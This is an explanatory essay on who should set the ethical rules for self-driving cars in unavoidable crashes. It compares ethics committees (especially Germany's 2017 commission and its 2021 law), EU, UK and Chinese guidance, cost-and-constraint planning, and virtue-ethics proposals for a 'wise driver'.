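# Who should decide the ethics of self-driving cars: expert committees, virtue ethics, imitation of human behaviour and other proposals

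## What a self-driving car has to decide, and who could decide it

A self-driving car drives without a human at the controls, at least in some places. Engineers write and train its software in advance, and that software determines how much room the car leaves beside a cyclist and what it does when a crash is unavoidable. The ethical questions are how the car should behave when people's safety is at stake, and who may decide that for everyone else on the road. Philosophers, engineers, lawyers and psychologists have proposed rival answers. Some want governments to appoint experts to write the rules. Others want cars to copy what ordinary people do, or to have settings that each owner can adjust.

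In *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018) give the example of a self-driving car on a street with parked cars on one side and a pavement on the other. A child steps out from behind the parked cars, too close for the car to stop. If the pavement is empty, the car should swerve onto it even though traffic law forbids driving there, and Bergmann and colleagues think every ethical view would agree. Now suppose an adult is walking on the pavement and the car would hit them if it swerved. This is a dilemma situation, in which every available manoeuvre harms or endangers someone. Perhaps the child's life should come first, or perhaps the adult, who is walking where pedestrians belong, has a stronger claim to protection than someone who stepped carelessly into the road.

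### Why braking in lane is also a choice

Bergmann and colleagues argue that having the car just brake and stay in its lane is itself an ethical position, although many people think it spares everyone a moral decision. A car that always stays in its lane would hit the child for the sake of a traffic rule even if the pavement were empty. If five children ran out, it would hit them rather than one adult on the pavement. Anyone who relaxes the rule when the pavement is empty has begun to decide which reasons justify leaving the lane, and must then decide whether saving five lives is one of them.

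The rule still has reasonable arguments in its favour. Pedestrians can rely on the pavement being safe, other drivers can predict what the car will do, and the software does not have to tell children from adults. But somebody has to weigh these advantages against the lives that swerving would have saved.

The example is one of what philosophers call trolley problems. The German jurist Hans Welzel described an early version in 1951, and the British philosopher Philippa Foot made it famous in 1967. In Foot's version, a runaway tram will kill five men working on the track ahead unless its driver steers it onto another track, where it will kill one. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson later replaced the driver with a bystander at a lever, and then with a bystander on a footbridge who can stop the trolley only by pushing a fat man into its path. Most people would steer or pull the lever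 but balk at pushing the man, although each action would kill one person to save five. Philosophers use such contrasts to find out which features of a situation matter morally.

According to Bergmann and colleagues, the philosophical principle closest to "brake and stay in lane" is the doctrine of doing and allowing, which holds that doing harm is worse than letting it happen. On a rigid reading, a driver should let five people die rather than act and kill one. However, the doctrine is a weaker defence for a car than for a bystander. Foot pointed out that the driver of a runaway tram kills somebody whichever track he takes, so his choice is between killing one and killing five. A car that brakes too late and strikes a child is more like the tram driver than a bystander who does nothing.

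### Four theories of right action

Utilitarianism is the best-known form of consequentialism, the view that only the consequences of an act make it right or wrong. Utilitarians measure consequences by people's well-being, or by how far their preferences are satisfied, and count everyone's equally. They would steer the tram towards the one man. With one child against one adult, the numbers are equal, so a utilitarian has to compare other things, such as who is likelier to survive the impact and how many years of life each stands to lose. Bergmann and colleagues note that the theory appeals to programmers partly because it always yields a definite course of action, which a computer needs. They regard this as a technical advantage rather than an ethical one.

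For a deontologist, some acts are wrong even when they lead to a better result, because they breach a duty or violate someone's rights. Immanuel Kant held that nobody may use a person merely as a means, which rules out pushing the man off the footbridge. Thomson's version permits redirecting an existing threat to spare lives but forbids creating a new one. This distinction is hard to apply to the self-driving car, and deontologists who accept it can disagree about whether the car may swerve. The car is already a threat to the child, so swerving may count as redirecting that threat, but the adult on the pavement was in no danger until the car turned.

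In virtue ethics, right conduct is what a person of good character and sound judgement would do, and in the Aristotelian tradition no formula replaces that judgement. Asked about the child and the adult, a virtue ethicist may well start with the seconds before the dilemma and say that a good driver would already have slowed down when passing a row of parked cars on a street with children about.

Contractualists ask which principles people could justify to one another. T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. John Rawls, writing about the basic institutions of society, imagined people choosing principles without knowing what position in society they would occupy. To choose a rule for self-driving cars, a contractualist compares people's objections to each possible rule and looks for the one whose strongest objection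 is easiest to answer. The adult can object to any rule that lets cars mount an occupied pavement, since it would take away the one place where walkers are safe. The child's parents can object to a rule that makes a moment's carelessness fatal.

### What changes when an engineer decides

A human driver in that street has perhaps a second to react, and people tend to forgive what the driver does in that time. Engineers have months to decide how the car should respond. They can simulate the scene and consult lawyers, and they cannot claim afterwards that they panicked. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, expect courts and the public to examine a car's control algorithms closely whenever it injures someone.

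The engineers' choice also affects far more crashes than a driver's reflex, because a company that installs the same software throughout its fleet gives every car the same response. This makes the choice a policy, with effects that a single act lacks. Gerdes and Thornton borrow an example from the transport researcher Noah Goodall, in which a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists aims for the one wearing a helmet, who is more likely to survive. Doing this once may save a life, but as a standing rule it makes riders with helmets more likely to be hit, which gives them a reason not to wear one.

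Such fleets now carry paying passengers. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, operates in 15 American cities, according to TechSpot's *Robotaxi race heats up in Las Vegas as Hyundai and Uber enter* (2026). Tesla offers driverless rides in five cities in Texas and three in Florida. In Las Vegas, Amazon-owned Zoox and Hyundai's Motional compete with Waymo. Tesla's cars in the San Francisco Bay Area carry supervising drivers because of California's rules, according to Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*. Waymo's cars run without drivers there, and the company completed about 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to the regulator's data cited in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo's whole fleet numbered roughly 4,000 cars in October, and Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000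 Cars By The End Of 2027* relays a report that the company wants 20,000 by the end of 2027.

The Chinese company Baidu runs driverless services in Shenzhen and Dubai and is testing in London and Hong Kong, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), an account of the company's third-quarter results. Baidu says it is present in 30 cities, including some where it only tests.

### How a theory becomes steering and braking

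Gerdes and Thornton, two Stanford engineers, show how parts of ethical theory translate into the mathematics of a car's planner, the software that selects a path and the steering, braking and acceleration to follow it. They work with optimal control, a method that engineers first developed for rockets. The designer writes down a cost function, and the planner searches for the control inputs that make the cost as low as possible. Their simplest example is a car that should follow a desired path smoothly:

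J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

Here e(i) is the gap between the car's predicted path and the desired one at moment i, δ is the steering angle, C₁ and C₂ are weights, and each sum covers the next few moments of driving. If a designer raises C₂, the car steers more gently but drifts a little more from the desired path.

Minimising a cost is a mathematical form of consequentialism. If the designer could include expected injuries in the cost J, the planner would select the least harmful action at each moment. Gerdes and Thornton doubt that this can work on its own. The designer has to decide whose injuries count. A car that minimises total harm may sacrifice its own passenger, which buyers will dislike, but one that mainly protects its passenger would give little weight to avoiding pedestrians, since hitting a pedestrian is less dangerous to the passenger than hitting another vehicle.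 The calculation also requires information that the sensors may not supply, such as a person's posture or whether a cyclist is wearing a helmet.

Deontological rules correspond to constraints, limits that the planner may not cross however much that would improve the plan in other respects. "Do not hit a pedestrian" can become a ban on every path that would hit one. The car then avoids the collision whenever a feasible path does, however abrupt the steering. A designer could try to get the same effect by giving such a collision a million times the weight of a jerk of the wheel, but very unequal weights can make the calculation unstable and produce extreme manoeuvres.

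In a dilemma, no available path satisfies all the car's rules, but the car must still do something. Engineers handle this with soft constraints. The planner obeys every rule when it can, and when it can't, it assigns a large penalty to breaking each one. The relative sizes of the penalties rank the rules. Gerdes and Thornton propose a ranking modelled on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The car should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist; it should not hit another vehicle, unless that is the only way to avoid hitting a pedestrian or cyclist; and it should not hit any other object, unless a higher rule requires it. This ranking needs only a rough classification of objects and no estimate of injury. It will sometimes give a worse result than a full calculation would, for example by wrecking property to avoid a slight injury, but Gerdes and Thornton suggest that society might accept this in exchange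 for cars designed with a clear respect for human life.

The ranking treats the child and the adult equally because both are pedestrians, so a lower-ranked consideration breaks the tie. Suppose the car assigns a penalty of 1,000,000 to hitting any pedestrian, 500 to mounting the kerb and 20 to a sharp turn. Staying in lane totals 1,000,000 and swerving totals 1,000,520, so the car stays in lane and hits the child. An engineer may have chosen the 500 only to keep the car off pavements in ordinary traffic, but here it determines who gets hurt, even if nobody ever discussed such a case.

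Traffic law raises a similar but milder problem. In one of Gerdes and Thornton's simulations, an obstacle blocks the car's lane. If the lane markings are hard constraints, the car stops behind the obstacle and stays there, adding to the blockage, whereas soft constraints let it pass when the way is clear. Gerdes and Thornton favour firm rules about collisions and weighted costs for most traffic law, which is roughly how people drive. A Stanford thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, likewise compares rules to deontology and costs to consequentialism, and adds virtue ethics as a further guide to the planner's design.

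The scheme dates from a time when engineers usually built perception, planning and control as separate modules. Some developers have since moved to "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI system turns sensor data into a driving path (설, 2026, *美 웨이모는 도쿄·中바이두는 런던…韓 자율주행 어디까지 왔나*, a Korean survey of the industry). Such a system may have no kerb penalty for anyone to inspect. Its priorities come from the driving examples and scores used in training, so they are harder to identify, but people still chose those examples and scores.

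### Authority and content

Gerdes and Thornton hope that a shared language of costs and constraints will let programmers, regulators and road users discuss priorities openly. But a shared language would not settle which of them makes the final decision. The debate often confuses this question with the question of where a good rule would come from. Menon and Alexander's *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles* gives primary importance to stating the ethical principles behind a decision, and to informed consent and the acceptance of risk. A company could publish an admirable principle that nobody outside the firm had agreed to, or win wide consent for a rule it could not defend.

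The main positions differ on both points. One of them, the careful and competent driver, is named after the idealised human driver whose safety British law uses as the standard for self-driving cars.

| Position | Who has the authority to decide | Where the content of the rule comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics committee | Appointed experts, usually acting for a government | Ethical theory and legal principle, as the members argue them out |
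| Virtue ethics | Left open; in practice, whoever picks the model of a good driver | The character and judgement of that driver |
| Imitation of human behaviour | Left open; in practice, whoever picks the people to observe | What people do in the same circumstances |
| Public vote | The public, or those of its members who take part | The preferences that voters state |
| Owners' settings | Each owner, within legal limits | The owner's own values |
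| Careful and competent driver | Legislators, regulators and courts | The law's idea of a good human driver |
| No outside rule | The manufacturer | Its engineers' priorities |

Entries from different columns can be combined in other ways. A committee could order manufacturers to copy observed behaviour, and voters could adopt a utilitarian rule. An objection to a position may therefore apply to only one part of it. For example, evidence that people protect themselves at others' expense when they drive is a reason not to build cars that copy them, but it doesn't settle whether those people should vote on what the cars do.

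The two entries marked "left open" are questions that defenders of virtue ethics and imitation still have to answer. Both proposals describe what a good rule would look like, but neither specifies whose idea of a good driver should prevail or whose behaviour the cars should copy. If no law or public body decides this, the manufacturer does.

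## Rules set by ethics committees

Instead of leaving the matter to manufacturers, a government can appoint an ethics committee, a group of experts who issue rules or advice on how self-driving cars should behave. Germany did this in 2016. Its commission wrote twenty rules, several of them about unavoidable crashes, and some of these were included in a 2021 law.

### The case for a committee

Supporters of ethics committees argue that writing a good rule requires knowing what a car's sensors can tell apart, how courts treat a driver who kills one person to save another, and what each moral theory implies. Few people know all of this. On a committee, an engineer can point out that a proposed rule depends on information the car will not have, and a lawyer can point out that the rule is unconstitutional.

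A committee can also propose the same rule for all cars. Without a common rule, a firm whose cars did more to protect pedestrians might lose customers to a firm whose cars favoured their passengers. A common rule removes that pressure, and pedestrians can expect the same treatment from every company's cars.

Another argument for committees is that they can protect individual rights. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024) recount in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* that people in the Moral Machine, an online experiment with millions of participants, tended to spare those of higher social status. If a government copied such preferences into software, some people's lives would count for less because of their position in society. A committee that starts from constitutional rights can reject these preferences, however popular they are.

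Manufacturers have their own reason to want rules. *Driving responsible innovation in self-driving vehicles* (2022), an announcement by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government advisory body, argues that developers need clarity about regulation and that the public needs confidence in the cars' safety and fairness. A firm that knows the rules before it designs a car can later show that it followed them. Without clear rules, it may not learn what the law requires until a court decides a case about a fatal crash.

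A parliament could provide a common rule, protect minorities and give manufacturers certainty without a committee. The argument specific to committees is that their members have expertise and can spend months on cases that a legislature might discuss for an afternoon.

### The German Ethics Commission

Germany's transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) to develop "the necessary ethical guidelines". It first met on 30 September 2016 and published its report in June 2017. Udo Di Fabio, a law professor and former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the commission. The other thirteen members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, senior managers from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the heads of the country's automobile club and its federation of consumer organisations.

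The members divided the work among five groups. Eric Hilgendorf, a professor of criminal law, led the group on unavoidable harm. The other four covered data, the human-machine interface, the wider ethical context, and responsibility for software and infrastructure. The full commission met five times, questioned outside experts in January 2017 and rode in experimental cars from several manufacturers.

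Most of the twenty rules are not about dilemmas. Under these rules, the state should license self-driving cars only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, though some remaining risk is acceptable. Responsibility shifts from the motorist to manufacturers, operators and the bodies that regulate the cars. Rule 5 states that designers should prevent dilemmas by limiting where the cars may drive, improving sensors and brakes, and programming the cars to drive defensively.

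### The rules for unavoidable crashes

Rule 7 puts human life above property and animals. For example, a car must wreck a fence if doing so avoids injuring someone.

Rule 8 deals with decisions between one human life and another. The commission concluded that such decisions depend on the particular situation, including how the people in it behave, so they can be neither clearly standardised nor "programmed such that they are ethically unquestionable". This means that any program an engineer writes for them will remain open to moral criticism, but the rule does not ban programming them.

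The commission's legal reason rests on the distinction in German criminal law between unlawful and culpable acts. A driver who kills one person to save others acts unlawfully, but a court may later decide not to blame the driver because of the emergency. An engineer who programs a car to make the same choice does so months earlier, when there is no emergency. The commission therefore doubted that anyone could turn a court's decision to excuse one driver into a general instruction for machines. It suggested that an independent public agency should collect the lessons of real crashes.

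The commission also had a moral reason, which it illustrated with a car on a hillside road and several children playing ahead. A human driver decides whether to go over the cliff and die or risk killing the children. If the car drives itself, a programmer has made that decision in advance. Even if the programmer gets it right, the person who dies has not chosen it, and the commission feared a paternalistic state that prescribed the correct way to die. This worry applies more to the owner of a private car than to a passenger in a robotaxi. Bus passengers already leave such decisions to the driver, and few of them think this takes away their moral freedom.

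Rule 9, which contains the firmest prohibitions, forbids the car to distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution in an unavoidable accident. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, that is, treating one person's death as justified because it saves others. However, "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". People who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who do not.

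### Whether the rules fit together

One sentence of Rule 9 seems to forbid counting victims, and the next seems to permit it. The commission explained the difference by when the choice is made. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state would have used innocent passengers merely as a means of saving others. Those passengers were particular people already on board, whereas an engineer programming a car does not yet know who will be in its path. If the program lowers the risk to every road user equally, it is in everyone's interest when the engineer writes it, including those it later harms. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which injures a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand but reduces the danger to all.

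An invented example shows how much depends on the word "equally". Suppose a town of 100,000 people has ten dilemmas a year, each with five people in the car's lane and one on the pavement, and anyone the car hits will die. Cars that stay in lane kill 50 people a year, and cars that swerve kill 10. If every resident is as likely as any other to be in each position, swerving cuts each person's yearly risk from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 10,000, so everybody would have reason to agree in advance that cars should swerve.

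But some residents rarely step into the road. An elderly man who walks along the pavement to the corner shop was safe from these crashes when cars stayed in lane, but now one could kill him. The program lowers the town's total by raising his risk, so it fails the commission's condition. The condition is easier to meet when all the possible victims are in a similar position, as when two groups are crossing the same road.

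This suggests a consistent reading of rule 9, in which a manufacturer may program cars to injure fewer people among those who share a risk, but may not reduce the total by shifting danger onto someone outside that group. The commission did not state this reading, and other passages in its report are hard to reconcile with it. It said that killing or seriously injuring people by self-driving car is always wrong. It added that if several lives are already in immediate danger, it may be reasonable to demand the action that kills the fewest people. The members did not fully agree on this point and recommended further study.

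The commission would not oblige people in a car to give up their lives for others, but it also held that they must not sacrifice people uninvolved in the risk. These positions conflict in the commission's own example of the hillside road. If the children count as uninvolved, the car may not drive into them, but the only alternative kills the passenger. The rules do not define who is involved, so they cannot settle the case.

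Rule 7 also fits poorly with rule 8. The commission knew that preferring damage to property could go wrong, for example if a damaged road tanker spilled its oil or the loss of equipment cut off power to a whole city. It adopted the rule anyway because it judged a rule that works in most cases better than one nobody can yet build. The same reasoning would support a general rule for choosing between lives, however varied the situations. The refusal to write one must therefore rest on human dignity and the special position of life in German constitutional law. Someone who rejects that view of dignity has much less reason to accept rule 8.

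### The child, the adult and the German rules

When a child might step into the road, most of the rules' guidance applies to the seconds before the child appears. A car driving defensively should slow down beside a row of parked cars. If a child still steps out and the pavement is empty, the priority of life favours swerving, since an injury matters far more than a damaged kerb or wheel.

Once an adult is walking on the pavement, the car must not favour the child for being young, and counting injuries does not help because the numbers are equal. The adult looks like the clearest case of someone not involved in creating the risk. If the child became involved by stepping into the road, the car should brake, stay in its lane and hit the child. But one could also argue that only people who put motor vehicles on the road create the risks of traffic, in which case neither pedestrian is involved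 and rule 9 does not determine which of them to protect. Rule 8 offers no answer either, so the engineer's kerb penalty may still determine what the car does.

The rules are harder to apply when five children are in the road. The ban on offsetting victims protects the adult, but the commission's remark about several lives already in danger gives some support to saving the children. Its members could not agree on how far to take that remark.

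Real cars would also have to work with probabilities. The German lawyer von Ungern-Sternberg (2019), in *Tod durch Algorithmus?* ("Death by Algorithm?"), describes a car that can either stay in its lane, endangering three pedestrians on the road, or swerve, endangering one on the pavement. The pedestrian on the pavement would have an 85 per cent chance of injury and a 55 per cent chance of death. Suppose each of the three on the road had a 15 per cent chance of dying. The expected number of deaths would then be 0.45 if the car stayed in its lane and 0.55 if it swerved. If each had a 20 per cent chance, staying in lane would lead to 0.60 expected deaths, more than swerving. The German rules do not specify whether such a difference should matter. Overtaking a cyclist also imposes some risk without being called a sacrifice, and the rules do not specify how large a risk must be before imposing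 it on someone amounts to sacrificing them.

### From advice to statute

The commission could only advise. In March 2021 the German government sent parliament a bill to allow driverless cars on public roads in areas the authorities had approved. The bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), requires each car to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm to different legal interests is unavoidable, the system must take account of their importance, "with the protection of human life having the highest priority". If every possible course endangers human lives, it must provide for "no further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics".

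The government wrote in its explanation that it wanted to reflect the commission's main findings, but the provision contains less than rules 7 to 9.

| Issue | Ethics Commission, 2017 | Bundesregierung's bill, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| People or property | Accept damage to property and animals to prevent injury | Human life has the highest priority |
| Age, gender, constitution | No distinction between potential victims | No weighting by personal characteristics |
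| One life or several | No offsetting, though programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable | A general aim of avoiding and reducing harm |
| Uninvolved people | Those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice them | Nothing in the provision on unavoidable harm |

Two manufacturers could therefore read the law in opposite ways. One might take the aim of reducing harm as an instruction to hit one adult rather than five children. The other might cite the constitution's guarantee of human dignity, which the government cites in its explanation, and refuse to choose by the number of people. The lack of protection for uninvolved people in the car's own emergency decisions is odder, because the drafters included it elsewhere in the same section. When a remote human supervisor proposes a manoeuvre to a stranded car, the car must refuse if the manoeuvre would endanger road users or "uninvolved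 persons".

The law also leaves other points open. The government's explanation lists age, gender, and physical and mental constitution as personal characteristics. Wearing a motorcycle helmet is probably not one, so the law may permit a car to aim for a rider with a helmet rather than one without. Being inside the car is hardly a personal characteristic either, and the provision does not specify how a manufacturer should weigh its passenger against a pedestrian. The same clause also requires the car to obey traffic rules and to avoid harm, but it does not rank these duties for cases where they conflict, such as when a child runs into the road and the car could swerve onto an empty pavement. Paulo and colleagues conclude that German regulation of moral dilemmas "still remains ambiguous".

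The German government defended the general wording, arguing that lawmakers cannot list every dilemma and that an abstract rule gives programmers a better framework. This is a fair reason not to legislate for every combination of pedestrians, but it does not explain why the wording leaves out bystanders and the number of people at risk, since a general rule could cover both in a sentence.

Under the bill, the Federal Motor Transport Authority grants the permit for each model, and the manufacturer must make a binding declaration that the car meets the legal requirements. For a transitional period, this declaration was to be enough where the authority could not yet test a technical requirement. The manufacturer is therefore the first to interpret the gaps in the requirements. The car's keeper must store data about accidents, near-accidents and unplanned swerves, which the authority may collect.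 These records could help people learn systematically from crashes, as the commission had hoped.

The provision has so far been little used on German roads. The parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, reported in *Autonomes Fahren* (May 2026) that manufacturers had not introduced such cars in significant numbers, although test projects were running in many cities and some German firms planned robotaxis for that year. Early in 2026 the government brought a further bill to parliament to amend the road traffic law and simplify the terms for cars that still need a driver ready to take over.

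According to studies and companies cited by the research service, the main obstacle is the lack of internationally harmonised rules and technical standards, which keeps firms from selling the same car profitably outside Germany. A national committee can give manufacturers legal certainty through a common rule at home, but a car that crosses into Austria or Poland may be subject to a different one.

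### Brussels, London and Beijing

The European Commission set up a group of fourteen experts, mostly academics, under the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon. Their report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), makes twenty recommendations. Like the Germans, they decline to define the right outcome of every dilemma. They think it may be impermissible for a car to choose a particular person to hit, and that a car's predictions may be so uncertain that nobody can say exactly when ordinary risk management becomes a dilemma.

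Their solution is to judge the car by how it behaves throughout the approach to the crash. Its behaviour in the dilemma is acceptable by default if it followed the report's ethical and legal principles all along and could not reasonably have prevented the situation. On the street with the parked cars, an investigator would examine speed and distance before asking whether the car chose the child or the adult. Bonnefon and colleagues also suggest that cars might slow down and leave more room around young children, whose movements are harder to predict. This need not conflict with the German ban on distinguishing people by age, which applies only once an accident is unavoidable.

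The European report was not binding. Its opening pages state that its views do not necessarily reflect those of the European Commission. Mariya Gabriel, then the commissioner for research, welcomed the report and encouraged policymakers and manufacturers to follow up on its recommendations, according to ERTICO's *New recommendations for a safe and ethical transition towards driverless mobility*.

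In Britain, the government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles commissioned advice from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI). John McDermid, a safety engineer at the University of York, and Jack Stilgoe of University College London shaped the recommendations, according to York's *Latest Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation report features recommendations*. The CDEI's resulting policy paper, *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles*, published on 19 August 2022, proposed a committee to advise on the ethics and safety of the cars. The paper was itself expert advice, which the government said would inform later primary and secondary legislation. Parliament, not an ethics committee, eventually set the legal standard, which refers to a careful and competent human driver.

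China issued the most recent national guidance on 23 July 2025, when its Ministry of Science and Technology released ethical guidelines for research and development in driving automation. The guidelines came through the artificial intelligence sub-committee of the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee and cover every level of automation from emergency assistance to full self-driving, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Technology released Guidelines on Ethics for Driving Automation*. Wang's *Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation* (2025) quotes Gong Ke, a member of the sub-committee, as saying that innovation in the field must "fully consider the public's values and ethical concerns".

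The guidelines give priority to human life, inside and outside the car. When an accident is unavoidable, the system should respect life and actively look for ways to minimise harm, according to Li (2025), in *New guidelines pave the way for ethical automated driving*. Taken on its own, the instruction to minimise harm is closer to counting victims than the German rules are. But it does not specify whether one death is worse than three broken legs, or whether a person on the pavement has a special claim to protection. The document is guidance for developers and does not have the force of a statute.

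### Are the rules too vague?

The German rules contain no instruction for what a car should do about the child and the adult. Critics can fairly object that the commission left the hard question unanswered. Its members had the expertise and time to address it, but they left the choice to whoever writes the software.

Defenders can reply that a rule may be useful without settling every case. Rule 9, for example, prohibits cars that classify pedestrians by age and steer towards the oldest, and cars that protect their passengers by driving into bystanders. Laws against negligence are no more specific, and courts have applied them to new machines for generations. To fill in the detail, the commission proposed that guidance on programming should be public and subject to review by an independent body, and that a neutral organisation could keep a catalogue of traffic scenarios from which to develop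 common standards and tests.

The reply is convincing about the prohibitions but weaker where the rules permit more than one action, because a catalogue of scenarios does not help until someone decides which response passes the test. The commission's modesty would be easier to defend if its proposed agency had the authority to decide the remaining cases as well as collect them.

Vagueness also weakens the promise of legal certainty. The commission tried to reassure manufacturers by comparing crash-avoidance systems to airbags. A death caused by an airbag that inflates improperly remains a wrong, but the maker is not liable if it did everything reasonable to reduce the risk. The comparison works well for sensor failures and late braking. It is less reassuring when a car swerves as designed and kills the adult on the pavement, since nobody designs an airbag to injure one person to spare another.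 The manufacturer would have to show that its choice was reasonable, and the rules leave open whether it was.

### Who sits on the committee?

The other common objection is about membership. Two of the German committee's fourteen members held senior positions at car companies, and a third led the automobile club. The only woman on the committee was one of the two car company managers. No member came from an organisation of cyclists or pedestrians, although the rules determine how much danger they may face. Another minister could have appointed other members, who might have written different rules.

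Supporters can answer that a committee without the industry would know less about what cars can do, and that manufacturers were a small minority beside the lawyers, scholars and consumer representative. The rules do not seem written to suit the industry, since they forbid passengers to sacrifice uninvolved people, put responsibility on manufacturers and operators, and make licensing conditional on a safety benefit. But carmakers have little reason to object to the airbag comparison, or to the view that society may have a duty to introduce the technology if it prevents enough harm. The report records no votes, so an outsider cannot tell who argued for what.

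A government could meet part of this objection by appointing road users who travel without a car, publishing dissenting opinions and inviting comments on a draft. These changes would make a committee fairer and easier to check, but they would not guarantee that the public accepts its conclusions. Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, think it "far from obvious" that the German rules would win a consensus in practice.

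## Virtue ethics and the good driver

The German commission declined to write a formula for choosing between lives because such choices depend too much on the situation. Virtue ethicists believe the same about moral decisions in general, and they explain what people rely on instead. Applied to traffic, their account suggests that a self-driving car should drive like a good driver, one who is considerate and sensible as well as skilled.

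### Aristotle on character and judgement

Most virtue ethicists draw on Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, written in the fourth century BC. Aristotle thought of a virtue such as courage or justice as a settled disposition to act and feel in the right way. People acquire virtues by practice. A learner who looks for cyclists before opening the car door because an instructor insists does not yet have the virtue of care. After a few years the same person may look without thinking, and feel uneasy after forgetting.

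Habit alone is not always enough, because situations differ. Giving way is usually considerate, but a driver who brakes hard on a fast road to let someone out of a side turning may cause a crash behind them. Judging what a particular situation requires is a learned ability that Aristotle called phronesis, or practical wisdom. Constantinescu and Crisp (2022), in *Can Robotic AI Systems Be Virtuous and Why Does This Matter?*, describe it as closer to seeing a situation correctly than to applying rules. A virtuous person has the right aim and uses phronesis to work out how to achieve it. People gain phronesis from experience, which classroom teaching cannot replace.

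Aristotle also distinguished doing the right thing from doing it virtuously. To act virtuously, a person must know what they are doing, choose the act for its own sake, and do it from a firm character. A driver who stops at a pedestrian crossing only because a police car is behind them does the right thing, but not virtuously.

### Virtuous people and virtuous cars

Philosophers have applied these ideas to self-driving cars in two ways. Some ask which virtues people need when they build, sell and use the cars. Others ask whether the cars themselves can drive virtuously.

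Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, focuses mainly on the people involved. He draws on the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh's argument that a car's design affects how carefully people use it and how responsible they feel for what it does. Nyholm concludes that manufacturers should design cars that encourage users to be careful and responsible. For example, a car that sometimes needs a human to take over could be designed to keep that person's attention on the road rather than encourage them to watch a film.

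In *Technology and the Virtues* (2016), which covers technology more widely, Shannon Vallor argues that people need "technomoral" virtues to live well with new machines, and that moral expertise includes emotional and social intelligence as well as a grasp of principles. Companies and governments have published many lists of ethical principles for AI, but critics complain that developers rarely put them into practice. In *AI virtues* (2020), Hagendorff similarly proposes cultivating virtues such as justice, honesty and responsibility in developers. For example, an honest engineer at a car company would report a worrying test result even if it delayed a launch.

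This approach can work alongside an ethics committee, because even good rules need conscientious people to apply them. But it doesn't specify how the car should drive.

The philosophers who want virtuous cars start from the way engineers now build them. A developer shows a machine-learning system a traffic scene, compares its response with the desired one, and adjusts the system slightly to reduce the difference. After very many repetitions, the system has stable tendencies to brake, wait or change lane in certain kinds of scene. *Virtue ethics for autonomous cars*, a 2019 preprint by Kulicki, Musielewicz and Trypuz, argues that this is a form of habituation, the process by which Aristotle thought people acquire virtues. *Why teach virtue to a robot* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Love of All Wisdom, makes the same comparison. A car trained on examples would respond to a real trolley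 problem by generalising from its training data, much as people fall back on their upbringing and experience.

The comparison holds for repetition and correction, but a human learner can also ask why the instructor objected. Someone who learns that cars should pass horses slowly because horses panic can work out how to pass a nervous dog. A system trained only on examples of passing horses may not generalise in the same way.

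Musielewicz's doctoral dissertation, *On the Application of Norms within Driverless Cars*, published later in 2019, adopted the philosopher Christine Swanton's "target-centred" version of virtue ethics, in which an act is virtuous if it achieves what the virtue aims at. The target of care, for instance, is other people's safety. This version suits machines better than Aristotle's account, because a car can achieve the target whether or not it has any feelings about it.

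J. Christian Gerdes of Stanford is one of the engineers interested in virtuous cars, and had earlier worked with Sarah Thornton on translating moral theories into costs and constraints. His 2020 conference paper, *The virtues of automated vehicle safety*, discusses care, civility, courage and flexibility as virtues that developers could build into cars. A careful car, for instance, would leave extra room beside a cyclist, and a civil one would let a bus pull out. A car may need courage at a busy junction, where it could get stuck waiting for a perfectly safe gap. Gerdes acknowledges that virtue ethics offers less explicit guidance than the other theories.

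### Gibea and Uszkai's wise driver

The most developed version of this proposal is Gibea and Uszkai's *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles*, published in August 2026. Gibea and Uszkai focus less on crashes than on ordinary traffic, where self-driving cars have to interact smoothly with human drivers. They agree with the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich that trolley cases are a poor guide to designing a car.

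Gibea and Uszkai distinguish between skilled, good and wise drivers. A skilled driver controls the car well but may be reckless. A good driver is skilled and also cares about other people. Good drivers respect traffic rules because the rules benefit everyone, but they tend to follow them too rigidly in unusual situations that the rules do not fit. A wise driver has driving phronesis (practical wisdom) and understands what the rules are for and how people in that place actually apply them.

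Bucharest drivers, for example, expect one another to move off quickly at a green light and to merge briskly. A wise driver from Bucharest who visits Thessaloniki finds the streets just as crowded but notices many mopeds and scooters, and drives less aggressively because their riders are easier to hurt. Gibea and Uszkai also emphasise anticipation, the ability to read traffic and act before a problem develops. They sum up driving phronesis as knowing, in a particular setting, "what is permissible, how, and when".

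They aim for *functional* driving phronesis, since they do not believe that a car can have phronesis in Aristotle's full sense. They define functional phronesis as the ability of an autonomous system to be "action oriented" and to make driving decisions that depend on context and draw on knowledge from experience. A car with this ability behaves as a wise driver would, regardless of its internal processes.

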